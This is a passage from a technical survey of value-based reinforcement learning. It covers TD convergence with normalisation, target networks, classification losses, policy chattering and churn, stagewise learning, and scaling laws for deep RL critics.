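which is at most γ²b²/4. Without normalization, b can be arbitrarily large. With LayerNorm it is at most 1 in size, provided that no later activation stretches the features. The destabilizing part is therefore at most γ²/4, whatever policy produced the data.

Penalizing the last layer's weights slightly more strongly than this bound cancels what remains, and a smaller penalty is enough for the earlier layer. The theorem is that TD with these penalties converges without a target network if the normalized layer is wide enough.

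LayerNorm alone doesn't guarantee convergence. Suppose ten states all lead to an eleventh, every reward is zero, and the learner never makes an update at the eleventh state. The eleventh state's value is a shared weight w. Each of the other ten has the value 0.45w + 0.893uᵢ, where uᵢ is that state's own weight. All eleven feature vectors have length 1.

The TD error grows at a rate of 0.12 when γ = 0.9, the ten states receive equal updates, and every uᵢ starts at the same value. As the number of such states grows, the rate approaches γ²/4 = 0.2025. Normalization limits how fast the values can diverge, while the penalty guarantees that they do not diverge.

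The previous section showed that penalizing the weights can make estimates worse than guessing zero, so a penalty this large may do harm. Gallici and colleagues recommend using it sparingly, and only where LayerNorm alone fails. Their theorem also assumes smooth activations, parameters confined to a bounded region and step sizes that shrink to zero, and it does not specify what width is sufficient.

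### Atari without a target network

Gallici and colleagues built *PQN*, an agent with no target network or large replay buffer. It plays many copies of a game in parallel and learns from the latest transitions. Its targets average returns over several lengths, with λ = 0.65. According to *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), which develops a new network for PQN, the agent applies LayerNorm before its ReLU units. The theorem doesn't cover this agent because ReLU is not smooth and PQN used no penalty on Atari.

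Gallici and colleagues found that in practice LayerNorm was enough by itself in every environment they tested except Baird's star. There, LayerNorm and a small penalty together stopped the divergence, while the penalty alone made little difference.

On a standard selection of ten Atari games, PQN scored higher than PPO and trained in one hour, compared with 2.5 hours for PPO. It also outscored a deep agent with double Q-learning after the same number of frames, using 780,000 gradient updates to the other agent's 12.5 million. On all 57 games, with three runs each, PQN reached human-level scores in 40.

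PQN needed another 100 million frames to match the median score of *Rainbow*, a more complex agent that combines several improvements to the deep Q-network. But Rainbow takes about three days per game, and Gallici and colleagues estimate that PQN is 50 times as fast.

PQN differs from the older agents in several ways, and tests on the ten games help separate the effects of these differences. Scores fell substantially without LayerNorm. They were also much lower with one-step targets, which agrees with the 2018 study. Adding a replay buffer of a million transitions made training take about six times as long but left the final score unchanged, so the older, more off-policy data didn't harm the normalized agent. These tests compare only scores, so they don't show how often the values exceeded what the rewards allow.

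Target networks remain common. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (Kobayashi, 2026) describes them, along with ensembles of value networks, as essential to current deep reinforcement learning. Both use extra memory, and the delayed targets can slow learning.

Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning*, propose copying only the last linear layer for the target network and sharing all the earlier layers with the learner. For a game with 18 actions, this would mean copying about 9,000 weights in the largest network from the 2018 study, well under 1% of the total. It would be exactly the same as using a full target network if the features never changed, but in a deep network they do, and each change affects the target immediately.

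Vincent and colleagues train several successive Bellman updates in parallel to recover more of the lost performance. They report that the combined method closes the performance gap on various problems with a single network. According to the *iS-QL* project page, the method's gains come on top of those from LayerNorm, so the two seem to address different difficulties.

### Classification in place of regression

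All the methods so far fit values by minimising a squared error or something close to it. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) instead treats value estimation as classification. It divides a fixed range of values into bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin. The value estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities.

The target becomes a set of probabilities too. Their best method, *HL-Gauss*, uses a bell curve to spread each target over nearby bins. With bins one unit wide and the usual setting, a target of 3.4 gives 44% to the bin centred on 3, 38% to 4, 11% to 2, 7% to 5 and less than 1% to the rest. The network learns by minimising the *cross-entropy*, the standard classification loss, between its probabilities and the target probabilities. The agent still uses a target network.

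On 60 Atari games with 200 million frames of training, HL-Gauss scored substantially higher than squared error. It also helped agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games. When training on these recordings continued for a long time, play got worse with squared error but not with HL-Gauss. In networks with several interchangeable expert modules, the advantage of HL-Gauss was about 30%.

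A weighted average of bin centres can't leave the chosen range, so a range within ±100 would make soft divergence impossible in the 2018 setting. But this limit doesn't explain the improvement in scores, because when Farebrother and colleagues kept the bins and trained the average with squared error, the values were just as limited and the scores didn't improve.

Noise in the targets seems to matter more. The standard Atari test repeats the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time. Without this randomness, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well. When Farebrother and colleagues added random noise to recorded rewards, scores fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error.

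## When the policy moves too: cycling and churn

The linear examples so far mostly held one policy fixed and asked whether a learner could find its values. An agent that wants reward also acts on its estimates, so its policy changes as it learns. *SARSA* is a simple method of this kind. Its update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where a′ is the action the agent takes next, so SARSA evaluates the policy it is following. That policy is usually *ε-greedy*, which means greedy except for a random action with a small probability ε.

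When the greedy policy changes, both P and D change in A = Φᵀ D (I − γP) Φ. The expected update is b_π − A_π w, where π is the greedy policy for the current weights. All the weights with the same greedy policy form a *region*. Inside a region, learning is ordinary linear TD with its own fixed point.

The update jumps at the border between two regions. *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) traces this jump to the data. Two actions have equal estimated values at the border, so switching the greedy action from one to the other leaves the average target unchanged. But the switch sends the agent to different states, which changes D abruptly.

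### Each fixed point in the other region

Young and Sutton (2020) give a small example in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*. An agent goes left or right at a junction, and each path has two more states before the episode ends. The left path, through L1 and L2, gives rewards of −1 and then 1. The right path, through R1 and R2, gives rewards of −1 and then 3. Without discounting, the return is 2 for going right and 0 for going left.

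The learner has only two values for these four states. L1 and R2 share the value x, and R1 and L2 share the value y. At the junction the agent compares L1 with R1, so it goes left if x is larger than y and right if y is larger.

| Policy the learner evaluates | x | y | Choice that then looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Always right | 3 | 2 | Left |

An agent that always goes left visits only L1 and L2, and fits their values of 0 and 1 exactly. But L2 shares its value with R1, so the right path seems to be worth 1 and the agent switches to it. It then fits the right path exactly, and R2's value of 3 makes the left path look better. Each policy's fixed point lies in the region where the other policy is greedy. *Approximate policy iteration*, which fits the current policy's values completely before choosing a new greedy policy, therefore switches between the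 two forever.

Smaller steps don't stop the switching. Suppose the learner uses full returns as its targets. Episodes on the left pull (x, y) toward (0, 1), and episodes on the right pull it toward (3, 2). Both pulls move the values to the border x = y, and then along it to x = y = 1.5. There the left policy's update is (−1.5, −0.5) and the right policy's is (1.5, 0.5), so the two updates cancel if the agent goes each way half the time. The values stay near 1.5 while the greedy action keeps changing.

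*Chattering* occurs when the parameters converge but the policy does not. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term only in this sense, but other writers also use it for parameters that keep moving within a bounded region.

The agent earns an average of 1 per episode, half of what it would earn by always going right. With one-step targets, the two values meet at about 0.59 and the agent goes right in only 29% of episodes, which lowers its average return to 0.59.

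The example also shows that control can lack a loss surface even without bootstrapping. With full returns and a fixed policy, the learner descends a squared error whose minimum is that policy's fixed point. For a single surface to cover both regions, the two squared errors would have to match along the border, after adding a constant to one if necessary. At x = y = v they differ by 4v − 6, which varies with v, so no constant can make them match.

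Young and Sutton point out that policy-gradient methods with full returns avoid this problem. These methods adjust the policy's parameters to increase the expected return, which is a fixed function of those parameters. They can still stop at a local maximum, but they can't cycle if the step size shrinks suitably, and the best policy they can represent is always a stationary point.

### The same two paths, with the rewards rearranged

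Moving rewards between the two steps of a path changes the outcome without changing what either path is worth. In the table below, going right always earns 2 and going left always earns 0. Only the values of the last states, L2 and R2, differ from row to row. The first three rows are Young and Sutton's examples.

| Value of L2 | Value of R2 | After fitting "left" | After fitting "right" | Outcome |
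|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Right looks better | Left looks better | Switches forever |
| −1 | −1 | Left looks better | Right looks better | Keeps its first greedy policy |
| −1 | 3 | Left looks better | Left looks better | Always ends with the worse policy |
| 1 | −1 | Right looks better | Right looks better | Always ends with the better policy |

The second row has two fixed points. If the initial policy goes right at most a quarter of the time, the learner settles on left.

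The third row is the most troubling because learning reliably converges to the worst policy available. The learner can represent the better policy and evaluate it without error on the states that policy visits. But it chooses by comparing R1 with L1. It no longer visits L1, and its estimate of L1 comes entirely from R2.

Young and Sutton ran Q-learning on their three examples, along with two *actor-critic* methods, which train a policy and a value function side by side. They ran each method 30 times. Q-learning oscillated on the first example, while the actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of left and right. On the third example all three methods consistently ended with the worse policy.

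They also trained small deep Q-networks on versions of the examples in which the states had separate inputs. With four hidden units, the agents learned good policies, though very slowly on the third example. With two units, the agents again kept switching policies on the first example. On the third, 23 of 30 runs ended with values that favoured the worse policy, and the other seven kept switching. On the second, many runs approached the worse policy, but all of them eventually escaped. Extra capacity helped, but a larger environment could exhaust it too.

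### SARSA stays in a bounded region

Gordon found chattering in SARSA in 1996. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) repeat the experiment in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*. The agent chooses between actions U and L, which both give zero reward and lead to different intermediate states. The next step gives a reward of −2 after U and −1 after L, but the learner uses one shared value for both intermediate states.

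With ε = 0.1, the agent takes the greedy action 95% of the time. The shared value moves toward −1.95 while U is greedy and toward −1.05 while L is greedy. The estimates for U and L both follow the shared value, so they are equal at either fixed point. Both fixed points therefore lie exactly on the border between the region where U is greedy and the region where L is, not beyond it.

Random variation in the data is then enough to change the policy. When U becomes the greedy action, the shared value falls. The agent tries U more often than L, so the estimate for U falls faster and L soon looks better. The shared value then recovers, the estimate for U slowly catches up, and another random fluctuation can put U ahead again.

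It is less clear what happens when the step size shrinks. Zhang and colleagues cite Gordon's observation that this only slows the chattering. Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that the parameters would settle at a point while the policy kept switching. This may be too strong, because their equations seem to allow the parameters to keep moving as well. One solution starts with all three estimates at −1.05 and moves down the border toward −1.5, and another moves from there back up to −1.05.

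Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that SARSA's weights converge with probability one to a bounded region, given linear features and ε-greedy policies that change only between episodes.

The proof uses the on-policy convergence result from the three-state cycle. During each episode, SARSA is on-policy TD for some policy and moves on average toward that policy's fixed point. A finite environment has finitely many greedy policies, so one ball can contain all their fixed points. Far enough outside that ball, every policy's update points inward. Gordon's Lyapunov function is the squared distance from w to a large ball. It is zero inside the ball, so it gives no information about what the weights do there.

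Gordon calls the bound too loose to be a practical guarantee. Nor does it show how good the policies in the region are. Q-learning has no such bound in general because its data can be off-policy, although a 2025 theorem by Liu, Xie and Zhang bounds its weights when the agent's behaviour stays close to greedy.

### No fixed point, or several

In the left-right example with greedy choices, no pair of values is consistent with the policy it produces. De Farias and van Roy (2000) showed in *On the existence of fixed points for approximate value iteration* that this can happen in general. Approximate value iteration applies the Bellman operator for the best action and then projects the result onto the features. It may have no fixed point when the projection weights states by how often the current greedy policy visits them.

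Even with fixed sampling frequencies, the projected Bellman equation for Q-learning can still have no solution or more than one, as Lee notes. The condition on target updates described earlier rules this out.

Gopalan and Thoppe describe the long-run behaviour with a *differential inclusion*, which allows a set of directions at each point, because an ordinary differential equation can't describe it where the update jumps. Inside a region the set contains only the expected update, but on a border it contains every weighted average of the updates on the two sides. If zero is one of these averages at some point on the border, the weights can rest there even though neither policy has a fixed point there. When the updates on both sides point toward the border, the weights slide along it until they reach such a point.

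The test environment has two states and two actions. The learner is a variant of the deep Q-network with a replay buffer and a target network, but it uses linear features that can represent the optimal values exactly. Three runs started from the same weights, for which the greedy policy was already optimal. One converged to the optimal policy, one converged to a worse policy, and one ended up switching between two other suboptimal policies.

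The map of regions explains all three outcomes. Two of the four regions each contain a fixed point, one of which is optimal. The weights can also slide to a stop at a point on the border between the other two regions. Chance determines which of these three points a run reaches. A fourth resting point is unstable, so noise drives the weights away from it.

Their theorem covers linear SARSA and Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration and shrinking step sizes. It requires A_π to be positive definite for every greedy policy, which holds for SARSA but can fail for Q-learning. When this condition holds, the weights stay bounded and approach a set in which solutions of the differential inclusion can remain indefinitely, either moving or at rest. The theorem also assumes that states are sampled according to how often the current policy would visit them in the long run. Zhang and colleagues object that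 such samples are hard to obtain when the policy changes at every step.

None of these traps exists when the values are stored in a table. The update still jumps between regions, but in every region it reduces the largest error in the table, so this error is a single Lyapunov function for all the policies.

### Making the policy change smoothly

A *softmax* policy, the kind used earlier for linear Q-learning, replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one. It divides the values by a *temperature*, and a lower temperature makes the switch sharper and the policy closer to greedy. De Farias and van Roy showed that a fixed point always exists for a class of randomised policies. This follows from Brouwer's theorem, by which any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself leaves some point unchanged.

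In the left-right example, that point is x = y = 1.5 at every temperature, and the agent goes each way half the time. Approximate policy iteration reaches it if the temperature is above 0.5. Below that, a small difference between x and y changes the policy so much that the next fit overshoots. Updates with small enough steps converge at any temperature. Even when smoothing stops the switching, the agent still earns 1 per episode instead of 2.

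Several proofs use this idea for SARSA. According to Zhang and colleagues, Perkins and Precup showed in 2002 that SARSA converges to a point if it evaluates each policy fully and the policy is not too sensitive to the values. Melo and colleagues extended this result in 2008 to SARSA that changes its policy at every step. In 2019, Zou and colleagues added a convergence rate for a version that keeps the weights inside a ball.

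These conditions can force the agent to act almost at random. For example, with two actions, an ε of 0.1, and a temperature equal to the largest gap between action values that the ball allows, the agent takes the better action at most 71% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker result for policies closer to greedy. If SARSA's weights are kept inside a ball, and the product of the policy's sensitivity and the largest reward is small enough, the weights converge in expectation to a region smaller than that ball. They acknowledge that this region can still be very large and that the theorem doesn't establish how good the policy is.

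The size of the rewards matters because dividing every reward by ten has the same effect on a softmax policy as multiplying the temperature by ten. In Gordon's environment, SARSA chattered at a temperature of 0.01 and stopped chattering when Zhang and colleagues divided the rewards by ten. With rewards four times their original size, SARSA chattered but did not diverge. Each of these results comes from a single run.

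Regularisation can also help, as in the linear Q-learning method that Zhang and colleagues developed in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*. But a penalty alone doesn't fix the left-right example under a greedy policy. It shrinks x and y by the same factor at each fixed point, so the wrong choice still looks better.

### Targets that no policy could achieve

The maximum in Q-learning's target can also combine choices that the agent could never make together. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier named this *delusional bias* in 2018.

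Suppose an agent meets two junctions in a row and earns 10 at the end if it turns left at both. Using a single weight w, it estimates the value of turning left as w at the first junction and −w at the second, and the value of turning right as 0 at both. A greedy policy can then turn left at either junction, but never at both.

If γ = 0.9 and w starts at −10, the learner correctly values the second left turn at 10. The target for the first left turn is 0.9 × 10 = 9. To fit it, the learner must raise w to 9, which lowers the value of the second left turn to −9. The agent would then turn right at the second junction and never receive the reward that justified the target.

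If the data contain both left turns equally often, w settles at about −3.4, so the learner values the second left turn at 3.4 instead of 5. The error comes from the target for the first left turn, which is computed as if the policy also turned left at the second junction. Any greedy policy that turns left at the first junction must turn right at the second, so a consistent target would be 0, and w would then settle at −5.

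Young and Sutton see delusional bias as closely related to their own examples. In both, fitting values under one policy changes the estimates for other actions, and the agent then chooses a policy for which those estimates are wrong. Their examples show that this can happen without bootstrapping.

### A tenth of the policy in one update

Chattering in the small examples involves two policies on either side of a border. In deep networks, the greedy policy changes much more widely. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changes the greedy action. One update after the learner copied its weights into the target network, they compared the two networks' greedy actions on states from the replay buffer.

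On 15 Atari games with three runs each, one update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for a deep agent with double Q-learning, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network. At roughly these rates, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times over ten million updates. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

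Most of this *policy churn* doesn't seem to improve the policy. On Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the score had stopped rising. An agent can tolerate this because in many states several actions lead to the same return, but most changes were between actions with different effects.

Schaul and colleagues doubt that churn has the same cause as policy oscillation, which it resembles. Oscillation arises when the approximator is too limited to fit several policies at once, whereas churn increased with deeper and wider networks. They also continued training from a good agent while changing one factor at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the data distribution, and also when they replaced bootstrapped targets with full returns. It fell sharply when they trained only a linear function of fixed features. They attribute churn to noisy updates to a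 deep network, which change its action values in every state. Where two actions have similar values, a small change can reverse their order, and an algorithm that widens the gaps between action values reduced churn.

### Churn as exploration

To test whether churn helps an agent explore, Schaul and colleagues removed two sources of variety from its behaviour, the random actions of the ε-greedy policy and most of the churn. They reduced the churn by having the agent act with its target network, which changed only once every 120,000 frames, or 7,500 updates.

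| Random actions | Churn in behaviour | Performance of the double Q-learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Yes | Baseline |
| None after the first 2% of training | Yes | Good on many games |
| 1% | Mostly removed | Sometimes lower |
| None after the first 2% of training | Mostly removed | Collapsed on most games |

Performance collapsed only when both churn and random actions were missing, so churn can evidently provide much of the exploration that people attribute to random actions. That exploration may also be of a different kind, because the next greedy action often undoes a random one, while a changed network can keep the agent on a new course for several steps and probably favours actions that already look good.

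But agents have far more churn than they need. Schaul and colleagues also tested an agent that kept the usual target network but chose actions with a separate copy of the learner. Refreshing this copy about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit, though some games gained from more frequent refreshes.

Churn can also do harm. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) studies agents with both a policy network and a value network. Training on a small batch changes both networks' outputs for states outside the batch. The changed values alter the direction in which the policy improves, and the changed policy alters the values that the value network has to learn, so the two kinds of churn reinforce each other and bias later updates.

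## Forecasting what a value-based agent will learn

Churn and multiple fixed points make a single run of a value-based agent hard to predict. One might want to forecast the score the agent will reach, the values it will assign to the states it visits, or what it will do in situations it has never met. These forecasts need different methods, and some are better supported by evidence than others. Agents trained by policy gradient are a useful starting point because a landscape can be used to forecast some of what they learn.

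### A mouse that learns in stages

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained agents to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. Reaching the cheese earns 1, discounted by the number of moves. In the main experiment, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, trains the deep network that chooses the moves, using full returns and no value network.

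An agent's *regret* is the best achievable expected return minus the expected return of its policy. During training, regret stayed nearly constant for long periods and fell quickly between them. The agents typically passed through three policies.

| Stage | Policy | Mean learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, by way of the cheese if it lies on a shortest path | 126 |
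| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures how precisely the parameters must be set to keep the regret close to a local minimum. The volume of nearby settings whose regret exceeds the minimum by less than ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If the regret rises as a² + b² in two parameters, these settings fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If it rises as a² and b makes no difference, they fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. When the regret rises quadratically in every direction in d parameters, λ = d/2, so stage 1 has the same coefficient as a minimum of this kind in 57 parameters, and stage 3 the same as one in 657.

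The theory describes an idealised learner that gives each parameter setting w a weight proportional to exp(−nGₙ(w)), where n is the number of episodes seen and Gₙ is the regret estimated from them. A region's total weight depends on its lowest regret, G, and on how much volume lies near that minimum. Minus the logarithm of this weight is approximately

nG + λ log n

and the learner favours the region where this is smallest. While n is small, a simple policy with high regret can win. The regret term grows faster than the logarithm, so a more complex policy with lower regret takes over when

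n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in G)

With the coefficients for stages 1 and 2, the switch would come after about 8,900 episodes if the regret gap were 0.1, and after about 19,300 if it were 0.05.

A higher discount factor narrows this gap. Suppose the cheese is in the corner and the mouse starts five cells to the right of it. A stage 2 agent needs five moves, while a stage 1 agent wastes half its moves on the top wall and needs ten on average. Their expected returns are 0.922 and 0.835 at γ = 0.98, and 0.961 and 0.914 at γ = 0.99. The higher discount factor nearly halves the gain from leaving stage 1, and the real agents did take longer to leave it. Some skipped stage 2. But a smaller gap also weakens the gradient, which would delay the change even if λ had no effect.

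The rise in λ is a more distinctive prediction, and it held in 25 runs, with settings chosen so that most runs would show both transitions. The estimated λ jumped each time regret dropped, then fell gradually during stage 3, although the policy hardly changed.

The theory predicts the direction of change but not which policies will appear. Elliott and colleagues identified the stages by inspecting trained agents. They also leave open how the idealised learner relates to gradient descent. For example, the formula compares local minima, but a plateau that gradient descent eventually leaves may be a saddle point. Their main theorem assumes that no episode can have a higher return than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds for the mouse, whose moves have certain outcomes, but can fail when chance affects the return.

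### What changes when the agent learns values

REINFORCE suits this theory because regret is a fixed function of the policy's parameters and REINFORCE follows an estimate of the gradient of regret. A value-based agent's parameters also determine a policy, and therefore a regret. But if the policy is greedy, regret is constant within each region of parameter space where the greedy actions stay the same. Inside such a region, the volume of nearby parameters with regret within ε of the current value doesn't shrink as ε does, so λ is zero for good and bad policies alike. A softmax policy would make regret smooth and λ informative again.

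TD still wouldn't descend this smoother surface. In the left-right example whose last states are worth −1 and 3, a TD learner that starts by going right has zero regret. Fitting that policy's values makes left look better, so the regret rises to 2 and stays there. The idealised learner, by contrast, would favour going right more strongly with every episode.

Part of the argument survives near a single stable fixed point. Suppose we add steady noise of equal strength to every parameter of the three-state cycle. In the long run, the probability of finding the learner at w is proportional to

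exp(−f(w) / 2T)

where T measures the strength of the noise and f is the quadratic that the cycle shares with its reversed and two-way versions. A learner descending ½f with the same noise would have exactly the same distribution, although TD would keep circulating within it. For other stable linear updates there is also a quadratic that plays this role, and it is a Lyapunov function. But one has to calculate it from A and the noise, and it describes only one fixed point, so it can't compare policies in different regions.

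The frozen-target loss preserves a different part of the theory. While the target is fixed, the original version for supervised learning applies, and each target has its own surface and its own λ. But the switch from a simple solution to a complex one depends on accumulating evidence about one function, and each refresh of the target replaces that function.

Actor-critic methods lie between policy-gradient and value-based methods. If the critic only supplies a baseline to subtract from full returns, the expected policy gradient stays the same, because the baseline doesn't depend on the action, so the policy still descends its regret. If the critic's estimates also replace later rewards, their errors can bias the direction of the policy update.

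### Pictures of a frozen critic

One can still draw a critic's loss surface by fixing its targets. Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), in *Adapting Critic Match Loss Landscape Visualization to Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, did this for SAC agents learning to hold a simulated spacecraft at a fixed attitude. They saved the critic's weights every 5,000 steps and found the two directions in which the weights varied most. They calculated the loss across the plane these directions span, using one batch of data and targets computed from the final policy.

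When training succeeded, the surface was a broad, smooth basin and the weights moved into it. Liu, Guo and Gill made training fail by raising the step size from 0.0003 to 0.2 and shrinking the replay buffer from a million transitions to 500, among other changes. In one failed run, the critic's weights grew throughout training, with 96.5% of their variation along a single direction, and the surface had no closed basin. In another, the spacecraft also drifted out of control, but the surface was smooth and looked much like the one from the successful run. Only the weights' path differed, jumping between separate clusters.

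They conclude that the shape of the surface can't show whether control will succeed. The same is true in the w and 2w example, which has only one parameter. If w̄ = 10, the frozen-target loss is a parabola with its minimum at w = 10.8, and each later refresh shifts the parabola without changing its width. A plot of the loss at any refresh would show w near the minimum, even though w goes to infinity over repeated refreshes.

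Drawing the surface at several stages of training helps, and Liu and colleagues did so at 20,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps. But they chose the plane for all four pictures using weights from the whole run, so nobody could have drawn the picture for step 20,000 at that point in training.

Their companion paper, *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds a surface for the policy network. Its height is the average cost that the final critic predicts for the policy's actions in a fixed set of states. Errors in the critic change this surface too, so a policy can be at the surface's lowest point and still perform badly. These pictures can help diagnose a past run, but neither paper uses them to predict a later one.

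### Differences before averages

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares training to mechanics, with the loss landscape as the potential. It also lists exactly solvable special cases and simple empirical laws among the tools of such a theory. Value learning has examples of both tools, neither of which requires a potential.

A solvable case is a table of values under a fixed policy. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, split the error into the eigenvectors of P, the matrix of transition probabilities. If every state gets equal updates, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ shrinks as

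exp(−(1 − γμ)t)

A pattern with an eigenvalue near 1 hardly changes, on average, from one state to the next. Lyle and colleagues call such patterns *smooth*, and TD learns them last. Monte Carlo learning shrinks the error in every pattern at the same rate, exp(−t).

The bakery's two patterns are the average value of its customers (μ = 1) and the gap between regular and lapsed customers (μ = 0.5). At γ = 0.8, their errors shrink at rates of 0.2 and 0.6, respectively. The table shows a learner that starts with both values at zero.

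| Time | Regular | Lapsed | Share of average learned | Share of gap learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £9.95 | £0.93 | 18% | 45% |
| 2 | £16.88 | £2.90 | 33% | 70% |
| 5 | £28.47 | £9.46 | 63% | 95% |
| 10 | £35.91 | £15.96 | 86% | 99.8% |
| True value | £40 | £20 | 100% | 100% |

At time 5 the learner has an almost exact estimate of how much more a regular customer is worth than a lapsed one, but it still undervalues both by more than £10. An agent that only needs to rank its options could therefore act well long before its value estimates are accurate. This depends on which differences matter. A gap in value between two large groups of states that rarely lead to each other is also a smooth pattern, so TD learns it slowly.

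The same analysis explains why the TD error can be small when the error in the values is large, as happened on Baird's star. If the eigenvectors are at right angles, the squared TD error weights each error pattern by (1 − γμ)². At γ = 0.99, an error that is the same in every state has a weight of 0.0001, while an error that reverses sign at every step has a weight of 3.96.

Lyle and colleagues tested the order of learning on MountainCar, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. They divided its states into a grid and compared 25 of the smoothest patterns with 25 whose eigenvalues were negative. TD removed errors in the smooth patterns more slowly, as the formula implies.

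Predicting the order requires P, and predicting the values also requires the true value function, which the learner is trying to find. The formula also assumes real eigenvalues, so it does not apply to the three-state cycle. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) adds that when the eigenvectors are not orthogonal, the size of a pattern's coefficient no longer equals the length of the error's projection onto that pattern.

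*Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes beyond tables to linear learners with many fixed features. It uses methods from statistical physics, and assumes that Gaussian variables can replace the features, to describe how TD learns from sampled experience. The policy is again fixed, and this work gives no comparable forecast of the value estimates for an agent that changes both its policy and its features.

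### Marks left by early targets

With a fixed policy and linear features, the estimates a stable TD learner converges to don't depend on its starting weights, but a network's starting weights may have a lasting effect. In the example with values w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), the values rise and then return to zero, but u goes from 0 to about 2.9. An update to w now changes the two values in the ratio 3.9 to 4.9, instead of the original 1 to 2. If the rewards then changed so that the states were worth 1 and 2, this learner would begin with features in the wrong proportion, even though its estimates would match a new learner's.

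Lyle and colleagues looked for lasting effects of this kind in larger networks. They first trained networks on rapidly varying targets and then on a value function. The networks could fit the value function at the training states but estimated it poorly between them. This matters for TD because its early targets tend to be less smooth than the final value function, both because TD learns smooth patterns late and because rewards have not yet spread to earlier states.

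Another lasting effect is *plasticity loss*, in which a network becomes less able to fit targets that appear later in training. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) relates it to the *updates-to-data ratio*, σ, which is the number of updates per step of experience. Earlier work had linked plasticity loss to large weights. In the paper's experiments, the critic's weights grew larger as the ratio or the step size increased, so a smaller step size could offset a higher ratio.

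In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues described a related problem, *primacy bias*, in which an agent overfits to its first experiences. Hussing and colleagues later traced this partly to runaway value estimates. Whichever explanation applies, two agents with the same score can perform differently later because of how they reached it.

A high ratio σ also causes overfitting, which Rybkin and colleagues measure by comparing the TD error on the replay buffer with the error on the newest transitions. Smaller batches reduce the overfitting. On a set of simulated control tasks, the best batch size falls as σ^(−0.47) and the best step size as σ^(−0.26). Going from one update per step to eight therefore means cutting the batch by 62% and the step size by 42%. They acknowledge that these relationships are not perfectly predictable, but the two rules were good enough to support a forecast of the score.

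### How much data a score will take

Bootstrapped critics are still used, especially in simulated robot control, where researchers have done much of the work on forecasting scores. Rybkin and colleagues studied SAC and two later agents, BRO and PQL, on 12 tasks. BRO uses a larger, regularised critic, and PQL learns from many simulations in parallel.

Their forecast concerns D, the number of environment steps an agent needs to reach a given score. They fit the formula

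D = D_min [1 + (σ/c)^(−a)]

in which D_min is the amount of data needed even with unlimited updates. For BRO on the DeepMind Control tasks, c is 0.45 and a is 0.74. For SAC on four tasks from OpenAI Gym, c is 4.02 and a is 0.69.

According to these fits, going from one to eight updates per step cuts the data needed by 28% on the first set of tasks and by 55% on the second. Total computation only about doubles in both cases, because the agent uses smaller batches and takes fewer steps. One can therefore estimate how much extra computation a given reduction in data requires before starting the larger run.

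Rybkin and colleagues tested the formula on Gym by fitting it without the two ratios that needed the most data, and again without the two that needed the most computation. They also forecast the best ratio for their two largest budgets from smaller budgets. The points in their plots lie close to the predicted curves, but they report no overall error for these forecasts.

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, add a term for the size of the network:

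D = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

Here N is the model size, and the other constants depend on the task and the target score. The experiments used BRO and SimbaV2, both based on SAC, and the reported errors are averages over four tasks.

| Forecast | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Data needed, at settings used for the fit | 10.0% |
| Data needed, at settings in between | 14.9% |
| Data needed, at settings beyond the fitted range | 18.0% |
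| Best batch size | 48.9% |

The large error in predicted batch size does little harm, because many batch sizes work almost equally well. A batch four to eight times the predicted size needed only 19% more data. The balance between more updates and a bigger network matters about as much. For the same computation, increasing only the number of updates needed 26% more data on average than the recommended mix, and enlarging only the network needed 11% more.

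Small networks need small batches because the targets in TD learning move with the learner. Larger batches lowered the TD error on the training data, but in small networks they raised it on held-out transitions. To find out why, Fu and colleagues trained a second critic to fit the first critic's targets without influencing them. Even a large second critic had high held-out errors when the first critic was small, whereas a smaller second critic could match the targets of a large first critic quite well. The problem therefore lay mostly in the targets, and a learner that fits poor targets more precisely can end up with worse values.

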